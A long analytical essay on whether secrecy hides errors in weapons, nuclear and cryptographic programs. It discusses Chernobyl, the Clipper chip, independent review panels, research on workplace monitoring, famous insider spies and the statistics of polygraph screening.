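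Optimism and the wrong type of contract can therefore produce an overrun of this size, and a cover-up, without any special secrecy. Secrecy probably delayed warning of the A-12's problems by some months. It is much less certain that Betti would have acted on an earlier warning.

### Leningrad and Chernobyl

On November 30, 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear power plant damaged the core of its first reactor, releasing radioactivity. After an accidental shutdown, they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons, to force the reactor back to power. It was the first reactor of the RBMK type, which the Soviet Union also built at Chernobyl.

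In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the reactor's science, called for an additional, faster emergency shutdown system. A government commission set up after the accident recommended further calculations to test whether the existing system was adequate. The commission's members understood that the reactor's design had caused the accident, according to a later Soviet inquiry, which appears in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and nobody told the managers of the other RBMK plants the real cause.

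The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons, and Chernobyl to the ministry of power. The weapons ministry kept the investigation of the 1975 Leningrad accident to itself and would not let the power ministry's staff read the findings, according to *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), which draws on published sources, mostly memoirs. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, was at the Leningrad plant when the accident happened. When he asked to see the shift log the next day, he learned that the director had forbidden staff to share it with anyone from the power ministry.

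The Chernobyl accident on April 26, 1986, involved a related weakness. Each control rod had a length of graphite below it. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore increase the power. The IAEA's expert group thought this was probably the final step in destroying the reactor, though it could not be certain.

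According to Yusov and colleagues, the authorities responded to the 1975 Leningrad accident by requiring operators to keep at least the equivalent of 15 control rods in the core. The Chernobyl operators went below that limit. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The authorities had given them a rule without explaining it, which Feynman had refused to do at Oak Ridge.

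Better communication might not have prevented the accident. Engineers found the effect of the graphite in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. In 1984 the chief design organization told every RBMK plant that it planned to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and people apparently forgot about it.

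The accidents had many causes besides secrecy. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was part of the weapons ministry, whose institutes had designed the reactor. Managers rewarded electricity production, and Yusov and colleagues blame the Leningrad accident partly on operators who broke the rules to meet output targets. At Chernobyl, the staff changed a test procedure on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level. The IAEA's group believed that independent technical reviewers would surely have found the design flaws. The Soviet Union could have arranged such reviews without publishing anything.

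A similar failure occurred in the United States without state secrecy. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. A few months later, an engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could badly damage a core. The warning stalled inside the company. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, whose reactor the same company had designed, made that mistake, and about half the core melted.

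The two countries differed most in what they did afterwards. A US presidential commission published the history of the Three Mile Island warning within months, and US power companies set up an institute to share reports of accidents and near misses. Soviet officials were still withholding information after Chernobyl. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and did not reveal the problem with the rods. The international experts found this account plausible and largely repeated it, and the IAEA did not publish a corrected version until 1992. Secrecy was the main reason this second error, the mistaken diagnosis, lasted so long.

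### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. The computer scientist Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that each call would start with a copy of its key, encrypted with a second key known to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects American ones, had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret.

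In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the government's access without needing to know how the cipher worked. The chip sent the copy of the key in a 128-bit block. The encrypted key took up 80 bits, the chip's identifier 32, and a checksum, which the receiving chip used to check that the block was genuine, the last 16. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed.

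Blaze tried this on a prototype card that used the same scheme. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a fake block that worked took about 42 minutes on average. Two people could then talk using the government's strong cipher while sending investigators a useless key.

The US standards agency replied that the chip met its basic design objective of giving users secure communications while helping investigators carry out lawful wiretaps (NIST (1994)). This was partly fair, because few people would wait 42 minutes before making a phone call and most users would not try to evade wiretaps. But the delay mattered much less for email or stored files, and the people most worth wiretapping had the strongest reason to try.

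The secret cipher, Skipjack, held up much better. In 1993 the NSA let five outside cryptographers study it in confidence, and they found no shortcut for breaking it. The agency published the cipher in 1998. Academic researchers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, which suggests a thin safety margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

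The five cryptographers' public report covered only the cipher, which was sound, and left the rest of the system for later. The flaw was in a part they had not yet publicly assessed. That fits the idea that secrecy hides errors, but the designers may also have knowingly accepted the weakness, since they had only 16 bits left for the checksum after fitting in the key and the chip's identity. The government had also made the scheme a federal standard in February 1994, about three months before Blaze circulated his draft, so with a slower schedule someone might have caught the problem in time.

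### Are these failures typical?

These four cases cannot show that secret programs make more errors than open ones. They are well known because something went wrong, and a secret program whose engineers catch their mistakes early rarely becomes a case study. Lockheed's F-117 stealth fighter, for example, was as closely guarded as the A-12 and first flew in 1981, less than three years after full development began.

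There is also a bias in the other direction, because a secret program's errors may stay classified, while academics can build careers on finding mistakes in published work. A fair test would compare how long similar errors lasted in similar secret and open projects, but nobody seems to have done this on any scale.

Open fields miss errors too. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity over a network. It became a standard example in the field, but it took 17 years for another computer scientist, Gavin Lowe, to publish a serious attack on it. By contrast, the Clipper flaw became public about a year after the government announced the chip.

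Workers can also be ignorant of a hazard that isn't secret. In 1999, workers at a civilian fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured enriched uranium solution from buckets into a tank until a nuclear chain reaction started. Two of them died. Their company had taught them little about the danger, although the physics had been in textbooks for decades.

Reviewers inside a secret program sometimes find errors before outside researchers do. In 1993 the government published an NSA-designed method for computing short digital fingerprints of files. Two years later the NSA had the method replaced because of a flaw that it did not describe. Outside researchers published an attack on the original version in 1998. The NSA employs so many mathematicians that its secret work can have more expert readers than most published papers do, an advantage that a small secret project lacks.

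The best evidence that secrecy hides errors comes from cases where someone new gained access and quickly found a problem. Segrè noticed the danger at Oak Ridge on a single visit, and Christle's office found the A-12 overrun within two days. Such quick discoveries are hard to explain unless the restrictions had been keeping out people who could see the problem. These examples are selected, however, because reviews that find nothing, such as the Skipjack review, are less likely to be retold. They show that restricting access can hide a serious error, but not how often it does.

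### Rival laboratories

Secret programs can get much of the benefit of outside review without publishing anything, by giving security clearances to reviewers who do not depend on the program. The US nuclear weapons complex has done this for decades by keeping two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, that design the nuclear parts of warheads and review each other's work. The government opened Livermore in 1952, partly because Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos needed competition.

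This arrangement addresses several of the problems. The reviewers have the right clearances and can understand the design, but they did not produce it, and they work for a different director. They also have a professional interest in finding a rival's mistakes. US law now requires the laboratory directors to assess the weapons every year and to use "red teams" of experts to challenge those assessments.

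A National Academies committee studied the system in its 2015 report, *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. The committee thought peer review was generally in good shape but was more worried about design competition. The laboratories had not competed to take a new weapon design as far as a prototype since the end of the Cold War. The committee recommended contests in which teams would design, build and test prototypes, without nuclear explosions, so that designers would keep practicing all their skills.

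That is an encouraging judgment from informed people, but it does not measure how many errors the reviews catch. Rivals can also share blind spots. Designers at both laboratories learned from the same nuclear tests, and neither laboratory has been able to check a prediction with a full nuclear test since 1992. Sandia, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts, has no equivalent rival and has to find more of its reviewers among its own staff. A second laboratory is very expensive, so most secret programs could copy this only on a small scale, for example by giving the same problem to two teams.

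### Cleared outside panels

A cheaper option is to clear a few outsiders and let them ask questions. They can help even when insiders have already found the flaw. In 1974, engineers at Sandia warned that the electrical safety systems of some older nuclear weapons might fail in an accident such as a fire. Many of those weapons stayed in service for years. Secrecy kept the warning from the public, but the military also did not want to take the weapons out of service or pay to modify them.

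In 1990 the laboratory directors told Congress they were worried about one such weapon, a missile carried by bombers, and Cheney ordered it off aircraft on alert. The House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists with clearances, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of US nuclear weapons. That December, they reported that new computer models had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation in some warheads than experts had believed. Foster had once directed Livermore, so not everyone on the panel was an outsider. The panel's main contribution was probably to give Congress a judgment from outside the agencies responsible for the weapons.

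JASON, a group of several dozen scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, is a more permanent version of this idea. Most are university professors, many hold clearances, and they do much of their work together over the summer. In 2006 JASON reviewed research by Los Alamos and Livermore on how plutonium ages. It concluded that the plutonium cores of most US warhead types would last at least 100 years, while earlier official planning had assumed about 45 to 60. JASON was mostly checking the laboratories' work, and its agreement made it harder to argue that the country urgently needed a large new factory to replace the cores.

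JASON also chooses its own members, which prevents a program from picking friendly reviewers, but this independence has put its funding at risk. In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency stopped funding JASON after it refused to accept members the agency proposed. In 2019 another Pentagon office decided not to renew the group's contract, though the NNSA stepped in to fund its work.

Panels like these usually answer the questions a sponsor asks, using the briefings and documents the sponsor provides. The experts in Vienna in 1986 were independent and highly qualified, but they accepted the wrong explanation for Chernobyl because the Soviet delegation had not told them about the rods. A panel that can call for documents and speak privately to junior engineers has a better chance of finding what managers have missed or hidden.

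## What does being watched do to researchers?

Junior engineers who know about a flaw may keep quiet if they think the security office is reading their messages. In ordinary workplaces, monitoring seems to raise stress a little and do little or nothing for performance. It may also slightly increase misconduct. The evidence from secret programs is thinner and more mixed. People there get used to strict rules and can take pride in them, but they become very cautious when they can't tell what officials will hold against them.

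### What the statistics show

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, probably including many of the same ones. The table gives their average correlations between monitoring and each outcome. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

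| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples) | 0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples) | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Performance | 0.05 (37 samples) | −0.01 (32 samples) |
| Misconduct | no separate figure | 0.09 (11 samples) |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 percent of the monitored half were more stressed than the typical employee, compared with 46 percent of the unmonitored half. With a correlation of 0.19, the figures would be about 58 and 42 percent. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when people are monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people might also get used to monitoring, a possibility that Ravid and colleagues say researchers have yet to examine.

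Neither team found a clear effect on overall performance, though the 2020 analysis found a small gain on core tasks (0.11). In 2022 Ravid's team published a larger analysis, covering 94 samples and about 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and every form of it was associated with more stress. These findings weaken the case for a company to buy monitoring software to raise output, but a secret program monitors its staff to catch spies and might accept some stress in return.

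The misconduct result should worry a security office more. It covers deliberate violations of an organization's norms, such as loafing or wasting its resources. But 10 of the 11 samples came from real workplaces, where managers may have installed monitoring because people were already misbehaving.

In a paper first published in 2021, management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues tested whether monitoring causes rule-breaking or the reverse. They surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones reported more rule-breaking, including unapproved breaks and theft. They then gave about 200 employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who had been told they would be working under electronic surveillance cheated more than the others.

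Thiel's explanation is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct, because policing it has become somebody else's job. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on a task is very different from selling warhead designs, so the experiment is weak evidence about spies. It is more relevant to ordinary carelessness, such as leaving a safe unlocked.

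Newer studies do not all agree. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) followed 223 employees in China and found that monitoring was associated with better performance, partly through greater confidence. *The power of precision* (Deng, Lu and colleagues) found that monitoring by algorithm can make an organization seem fairer to its employees. Perhaps some people would rather have software measure their work than depend on a manager's opinion of them.

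Few of the people in any of these studies were researchers, and none worked under threat of espionage. Many of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled used undergraduates or clerical workers, and most took place in call centers or psychology laboratories. Half dated from 2009 or earlier.

Older experiments suggest that being watched may harm research more than it harms routine work. In 1983 the psychologists Charles Bond and Linda Titus reviewed 241 studies and found that the presence of other people speeds up simple tasks and slows complex ones, though only slightly. Teresa Amabile and colleagues reported in 1990 that people produced less creative poems and collages when they expected experts to judge the work. A security office, however, monitors who copies a file and doesn't judge the ideas in it, so it may harm creative work less than a critical boss would.

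### The hidden costs of control

Monitoring can also offend people who were already doing their best. Economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a version of this idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), using a game about restrictions on effort.

In the game, one person plays a worker with 120 points and another plays a boss with none. Each point the worker gives up earns the boss two. Before the worker decides how much to give, the boss can leave the choice open or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A purely selfish worker would give only the required minimum, or nothing if there were none. A boss who expects selfishness should therefore always set the minimum.

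Most bosses chose not to impose a minimum, and they were usually right. When the minimum was 10 points, workers gave an average of 17.5 points if the boss imposed it and 23 if the boss did not, so imposing it cut the boss's income from 46 points to 35. With a minimum of 5, the average gift fell from about 25 points to 12. With a minimum of 20, it fell only from about 27 to 25, which could be chance. Control made selfish workers give more, but many of the generous ones gave less, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust.

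Workers also gave considerably more when the experimenters, rather than the boss, had set the same 10-point minimum. The same effect might help a laboratory director whose security rules come from Washington, because staff may resent the rules without concluding that their own managers distrust them.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the main result. *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) describes several attempts in which imposing control did not reliably leave bosses worse off, although many workers still gave less when controlled. FORRT's replication catalog, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists one follow-up, a set of four repetitions, with a "mixed" outcome.

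Kessler and Leider then tried to find out when control backfires. Their subjects played a similar game 20 times with changing partners and could first promise, without being bound, to give 40 points, which would leave both players with 80. Control hurt the boss only when four conditions held at once:

- The players already had a norm of giving generously.
- The boss imposed the control alone, and it restricted only the worker.
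- The control was too weak to force much effort.
- The worker was someone who did not use control when playing the boss.

Control helped the boss when both players had agreed to it, and also when no norm of generosity existed.

A weapons laboratory seems to meet the first three conditions. Its scientists mostly expect to work hard, the rules come from above, and no rule can force a physicist to have a good idea. Heavy control is therefore probably riskier there than in a warehouse. The comparison is loose, though, because the game sets a minimum on what a worker can give, while security rules restrict what people may see and whom they may talk to. Weapons scientists also know why the rules exist, which gives them a reason to accept control that the students didn't have.

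### Curtains in a Chinese factory

Ethan Bernstein, a management researcher at Harvard, found a large benefit from privacy at a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. The factory floor was open so that managers could see everyone. Bernstein placed Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers, who found that their coworkers knew faster ways of doing the job but hid them when managers came by, because it was easier to return to the official method than to explain why they had left it.

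Bernstein then hung curtains around a few randomly chosen lines and compared them with the uncovered lines over five months. He reported in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) that output behind the curtains rose by 10 to 15 percent. The curtains hid the workers from passing managers, but the workers could still see one another and the company still counted what they made.

The lines were chosen at random, so this is better evidence than a survey, but few lines had curtains, and the workers may have responded partly to the novelty. If the same thing happens in research, the harm would be hard to see. Someone who worries that an unusual download or a late night at the office will trigger an alert may stay with the approved routine, and nobody will know what the unapproved method would have found. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment in a classified laboratory. A laboratory could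 run one without weakening security much, for example by keeping the logs but letting only a small security team read them.

### The federal loyalty program

Monitoring that can end a career affects what people say and read as well as how they work. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, and officials eventually checked more than four million people. They dismissed or refused to hire only a few hundred for disloyalty, but thousands more resigned or withdrew during the process.

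The social psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed several dozen professional employees of the federal government while the program was running, and published the results in the Yale Law Journal in 1952 as *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*. The employees described avoiding subjects such as racial equality and whether Communist China should join the United Nations. Some were careful about which magazines they subscribed to and which groups they joined. One said they would stop eating apple pie if Communists liked it, even though there would be no good reason to.

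The official rules required none of this. Employees did not know exactly what a loyalty board would count against them, so they guessed, and a cautious person assumes that many things will count. The Los Alamos scientists who in 1999 stopped proposing permitted projects with foreigners seem to have reasoned the same way.

Jahoda and Cook rightly called their study exploratory, because the sample was small and they had no interviews from before the program began. Senator McCarthy and others were making public accusations at the time, so some of these employees might have been just as careful in private jobs. Still, the interviews are good evidence of how fear spreads from a few dismissals to a much larger group.

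Modern reporting rules for cleared staff are more specific than the loyalty standards were, and employees can check the list of what to report. But one item, a colleague's unwillingness to follow rules, could describe a dangerous insider or someone who argues in meetings. Vague items like this probably discourage frank talk the most.

### Belonging to the weapons laboratories

Strict security can also draw people together. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived in Livermore in the late 1980s and got to know many of the laboratory's weapons scientists, though he had no clearance and had been an antinuclear activist. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes the clearance process as a kind of initiation. Investigators question a new scientist's friends and neighbors, and the scientist then gets a badge that opens doors closed to others. From then on, the scientist can talk with colleagues about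 work that must be kept secret from a husband or wife.

Gusterson thought that shared secrecy helped turn physicists with ordinary academic backgrounds into members of a weapons community. They also learned to watch themselves, deciding from day to day what they could say at dinner or church. Many of the people he studied were content with the laboratory and their colleagues, which suggests that background checks and locked offices don't ruin morale by themselves.

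Some experiments support this account. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had 63 college women join a discussion group, some after a very embarrassing initiation. The group turned out to be dull, but those women liked it more than the others did. Mark Travers and colleagues also found in 2014 that people judged the same foreign policy documents to be of higher quality when they believed the documents had been secret.

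This kind of status may lead people with access to think too highly of secret information and too little of anyone who hasn't seen it. The Pentagon official may have made this mistake when discounting an accurate warning about the A-12 because the analyst was new to the program.

Joseph Masco, another anthropologist, did fieldwork in and around Los Alamos in the 1990s and later wrote about the crackdown that followed the Wen Ho Lee case. He calls the new measures "hypersecurity" and argues that secrecy produces fantasy and paranoia as well as hierarchy. Scientists who had held clearances for decades now faced lie-detector tests, and many took this as an accusation because it suggested that the government no longer trusted them.

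This may be why the same community lived comfortably with heavy security in the 1980s but was miserable under it in 2000. Many of the daily restrictions were similar, but the scientists thought they meant something different. It also helps explain why some Los Alamos staff asked for stricter background checks while others were petitioning against polygraphs, since strict checks on newcomers protect the group but repeated tests of its members call their loyalty into question.

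Neither anthropologist could watch classified work, and both relied on people who had chosen that work and were willing to talk about it. Those who found the secrecy unbearable had mostly left or never come, so fieldwork at a laboratory tends to make its culture look more tolerable than an average physicist would find it. This bias matters for any organization that imposes such rules on people who joined without expecting them.

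### What seems to decide the reaction

People react better when monitoring looks limited and open. Ravid and colleagues compared different kinds of monitoring. They found that employees who knew more about how their employer monitored them were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.38) and felt more supported (0.37). More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22), although the performance figure comes from only six samples.

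A secret program cannot be fully open about its monitoring, because a spy who knows exactly what triggers an alert can avoid triggering it. The program can still tell staff what kinds of data it collects, who sees them, and what happens to someone flagged by mistake, which is probably what innocent people worry about most.

Rules also need to look relevant. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) argues that employers should focus monitoring on the kinds of insider who create the risk, including careless and opportunistic ones, and avoid collecting information about everyone. That would spare most researchers, but whether the monitoring looks relevant depends on its focus. Extra logging on the computers that hold weapons designs is easy to justify to the people who use them. A security officer may see extra attention to staff with Chinese relatives as just as focused,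 but the appearance of ethnic targeting led to a boycott after 1999.

The evidence that giving staff a say helps is weaker than one might hope. In the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, employees who had more control over how their employer monitored them thought the monitoring was fairer (0.26), and agreed control worked well in Kessler and Leider's game. But for *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed several hundred blue-collar workers at 29 companies in Germany, where the law gives elected works councils a role in introducing monitoring systems. Workers under more monitoring still reported more stress, and neither an influential works council nor a supervisor who consulted staff measurably changed that. Consultation may improve people's opinion of the rules without reducing their stress.

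The purpose of monitoring also matters, at least for attitudes. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring to judge performance or prevent losses was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20), while monitoring for safety or record-keeping was associated with slightly better ones (0.05, from three samples). Workers at nuclear sites wear badges that record their radiation dose, and presumably few mind, since the badges are there to protect them. People Matters, a trade publication, reports that GAO found some safety benefits from workplace surveillance in hazardous jobs, but also more stress where workers had to meet rigid targets.

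In a 2022 analysis, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring systems that gave feedback were associated with much lower satisfaction (−0.31) and higher stress (0.27) than those that gave none, although researchers often treat feedback at work as a good thing. These figures come from only a handful of samples, but they suggest that even a helpful message may mostly remind people that they are being watched. A security office's treatment of the first person who admits a mistake is probably a better test than its intentions of whether its monitoring helps or punishes. Los Alamos failed that test when officials went after staff who had reported lapses.

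It is also hard to trust people while watching them closely. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research for employers, cites a 2012 study suggesting that giving employees more freedom to manage themselves is unlikely to bring the usual gains in trust and good conduct if surveillance stays in place. John Hamre's commission wanted the weapons laboratories to rely on their cleared scientists' judgment and keep checks selective. If the 2012 result applies to the laboratories, one that announced it would rely on its scientists' judgment but did not keep its checks selective would see little improvement in trust or conduct.

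## Does heavy personnel security stop insiders?

Strict security seems to be only partly effective at keeping insiders from giving secrets away. Preventing such leaks could justify some stress, slower research and lost recruits, but vetting and polygraphs missed most of the insiders who did the greatest known damage. Limits on access have a better record because they reduce how much one person can take, but they failed against people whose jobs gave them access across those limits.

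Known spies are a biased sample. Almost all of them passed the vetting for their jobs, but this is partly true by definition, since anyone who failed would not have been given access to secrets. Famous cases therefore help explain how some insiders got past security, but not how often security stopped others.

### The Manhattan Project's spies

At least four people on the wartime staff of Los Alamos gave secrets to the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been a Communist before he fled to Britain. British security officers had a report of this but discounted it because it came from Nazi officials. Fuchs had been spying for about two years when he joined the British team on the American project, and US officials accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.

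Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist, arrived at Los Alamos at 18 and offered secrets to Soviet agents within a year. He was apparently not a spy when he arrived, so a background check could have found little except left-wing opinions. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who had belonged to the Young Communist League, passed sketches of bomb parts to the spy ring of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

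George Koval, who worked at Oak Ridge, was a trained Soviet military intelligence agent. He was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his family. The US Army later drafted him, apparently without learning that he had lived there, and assigned him to monitor radiation. He returned to Moscow in 1948, and the public did not learn of his spying until 2007.

A rule admitting only US citizens would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall, Greenglass or Koval. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who led the building of the first reactor and became a citizen only in 1944. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), which harshly criticized security at the weapons laboratories, thought the bomb might never have been completed without immigrants.

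The two most damaging spies, Fuchs and Hall, both worked at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had won scientists the freedom to discuss the whole problem. By June 1945 Fuchs could give the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

This counts in favor of compartments, since stricter ones would probably have forced the Soviets to piece the design together from more sources. But Fuchs's job was to study how explosives could compress the plutonium, so even strict compartments would have left him knowing much of what he gave away. The openness he exploited also helped his colleagues finish the bomb in 1945. Wartime leaders who feared a German bomb might have accepted that trade even if they had known about the spies.

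Compartmentalization was less effective against Koval. His job as a radiation monitor required him to enter many buildings, so he could pass barriers that stopped most workers at Oak Ridge.

Security at the sites did not expose Fuchs, Hall or Koval while they worked there. The first leads to Fuchs and Hall came years later, when American codebreakers decrypted wartime Soviet messages.

### Aldrich Ames

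Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for 23 years when he began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. That June he carried several pounds of documents out of headquarters in plastic bags and gave the KGB the identities of more than ten important sources. The Soviet authorities executed many of the people he betrayed. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

Critics of the polygraph often cite Ames, but they disagree about how many tests he passed. Zelicoff's *The Polygraph vs. National Security* puts the number at five or more. Zelicoff is a former Sandia scientist who resigned after the laboratory suspended him over his public criticism of polygraphs. Two official inquiries together describe only four tests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) mentions examinations in 1962, 1976 and 1986, and the CIA Inspector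 General describes another in 1991. Ames took only the last two after he began spying, and he passed both. The 1991 examination took more than one session, which may explain some of the higher counts.

The 1986 test did produce a warning. Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on recruiting Soviets and worried that they might approach him in Rome, where he was about to be posted. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. When FBI specialists studied the charts in 1993, they concluded that the examiner had never resolved the signs of deception, and they saw more in his answers about disclosing secrets. But they already suspected Ames by then, which makes it easier to see deception in a chart.

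In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living far beyond his means. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. He had let people think his wife's family was rich, but the colleague knew the family and knew it was not. Within two months an investigator had found records of large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over, and when he returned he worked on other leads.

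The CIA also arranged a thorough new background investigation and a polygraph, but the two examiners who tested Ames in 1991 never received the investigation's results or the information about his money. Both examiners later said this material could have significantly changed how they tested him. The CIA Inspector General judged that the failure to staff the financial inquiry properly had delayed identifying Ames by at least two years.

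An earlier false alarm had taken up some of the investigator's time. In 1988 he began a year-long inquiry into another employee who was spending far more than a CIA salary would allow. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance, but the agency took the employee off sensitive operations anyway. After that, Ames's story that his money came from his wife's family may have sounded plausible.

Limiting access seems to have helped more. In January 1986, after losing one source after another, the CIA division that ran Soviet operations gave only a few people access to its new cases. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that these new sources appeared to survive. But Ames had left the division for language training a few months earlier, which may explain part of the improvement.

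The agency later weakened some of that protection. While Ames worked in its counterintelligence center, he was surprised to find that his computer account let him read about double agents, which his job did not require. In his last post, he could copy secret messages from the terminals onto floppy disks.

Compartmentalization also made Ames harder to catch. The CIA Inspector General found that too much compartmentalization had widened the gap between the counterintelligence center, which had the tip about his spending, and the security office, which ran the polygraphs. A program can restrict access to its sources or designs while letting the people who investigate insiders share what they know.

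### Ana Montes and Edward Snowden

Ana Montes, a senior analyst of Cuban affairs at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was already working for Cuba when the agency hired her in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994. She spied out of conviction and took little money, so a review of her finances would not have exposed her. She usually memorized documents at the office and typed them up at home, which no bag search or download alert could detect.

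In 1996 a colleague reported a suspicion about Montes, and the report later helped the FBI identify her. An investigator interviewed her at the time and found too little to act on. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, remembered the interview and helped connect her to the case. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the NSA's site in Hawaii, partly as a system administrator, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret files about surveillance. Congressional investigators later estimated that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, far more than anyone could memorize. System administrators maintain the machines that hold other people's files, so they can often open files they don't need for their own work. The NSA's compartments restricted administrators much less than they restricted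 ordinary analysts.

Many people regard Snowden as a whistleblower, and US courts later ruled against one of the programs he revealed. A security office still has to plan for insiders who act from conscience, and they may have no debts or unexplained wealth to detect.

The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks by requiring two people to be present for some of its system administrators' most sensitive work. It also announced plans to cut the number of system administrators, then roughly 1,000, by 90 percent, mostly through automation. These measures limited the kind of access Snowden had used and put few new restrictions on mathematicians or analysts.

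### The arithmetic of polygraph screening

The 2003 National Academy of Sciences study illustrated the screening of a large workforce with a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. An examiner can treat mild reactions as suspicious, which catches more spies but also flags more innocent people, or count only strong reactions. The table shows the results of the same test under each approach.

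| How the examiner reads the test | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Spies who pass | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reactions count | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Only strong reactions count | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

The figures are consistent. In the first row, the test flags 80 percent of the 10 spies, or 8, and 16 percent of the 9,990 innocent people, or about 1,598. In the second row, it flags 20 percent of the spies and about 0.4 percent of the innocent people.

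The results look so poor because spies are rare. If a share *p* of the workforce are spies, and the test flags a share *s* of spies and a share *f* of innocent people, then the chance that a flagged person is a spy is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the first row, a spy is five times as likely as an innocent person to fail. But there are 999 innocent people for every spy, so innocent people who fail still outnumber spies who fail by about 200 to 1.

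The same test would be much more useful to a detective who had five suspects and knew that one was guilty. It would have an 80 percent chance of flagging the guilty suspect and a 16 percent chance of flagging each of the four innocent ones, so a suspect who failed would more likely than not be guilty. This is why a scientist can reasonably accept polygraphs in a criminal investigation and reject them for screening.

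Retesting helps less than one might hope. If the 1,606 people who failed took a second test with the same error rates and unrelated errors, about six spies and 256 innocent people would fail again. In practice the errors would be related, because someone who is nervous during the first test will probably be nervous during the second.

An agency could defend the stricter reading because investigating 41 people to find two spies might be worthwhile, provided that investigators could tell who was guilty and treated the other 39 decently. But eight spies would have a passed test on their records, which might make colleagues and investigators less suspicious of them.

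The real numbers are probably worse than the example. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee examined 57 studies in which examiners asked about a specific incident, and found that the test did much better than chance. The committee thought screening was almost certainly less accurate because the questions are vaguer. An honest physicist, for example, may not be sure whether a remark at a conference revealed classified information.

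Four years earlier, a panel of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, had made a similar calculation in *Polygraphs and Security* (1999). They assumed 5,000 employees, 1 percent of whom were disloyal, and a test that classified 90 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 45 of the 50 disloyal employees and 495 of the 4,950 loyal ones, so about 92 percent of the people who failed would be loyal. Fifty disloyal employees is an implausibly large number. If there were only five, more than 99 percent of the people who failed would be loyal.

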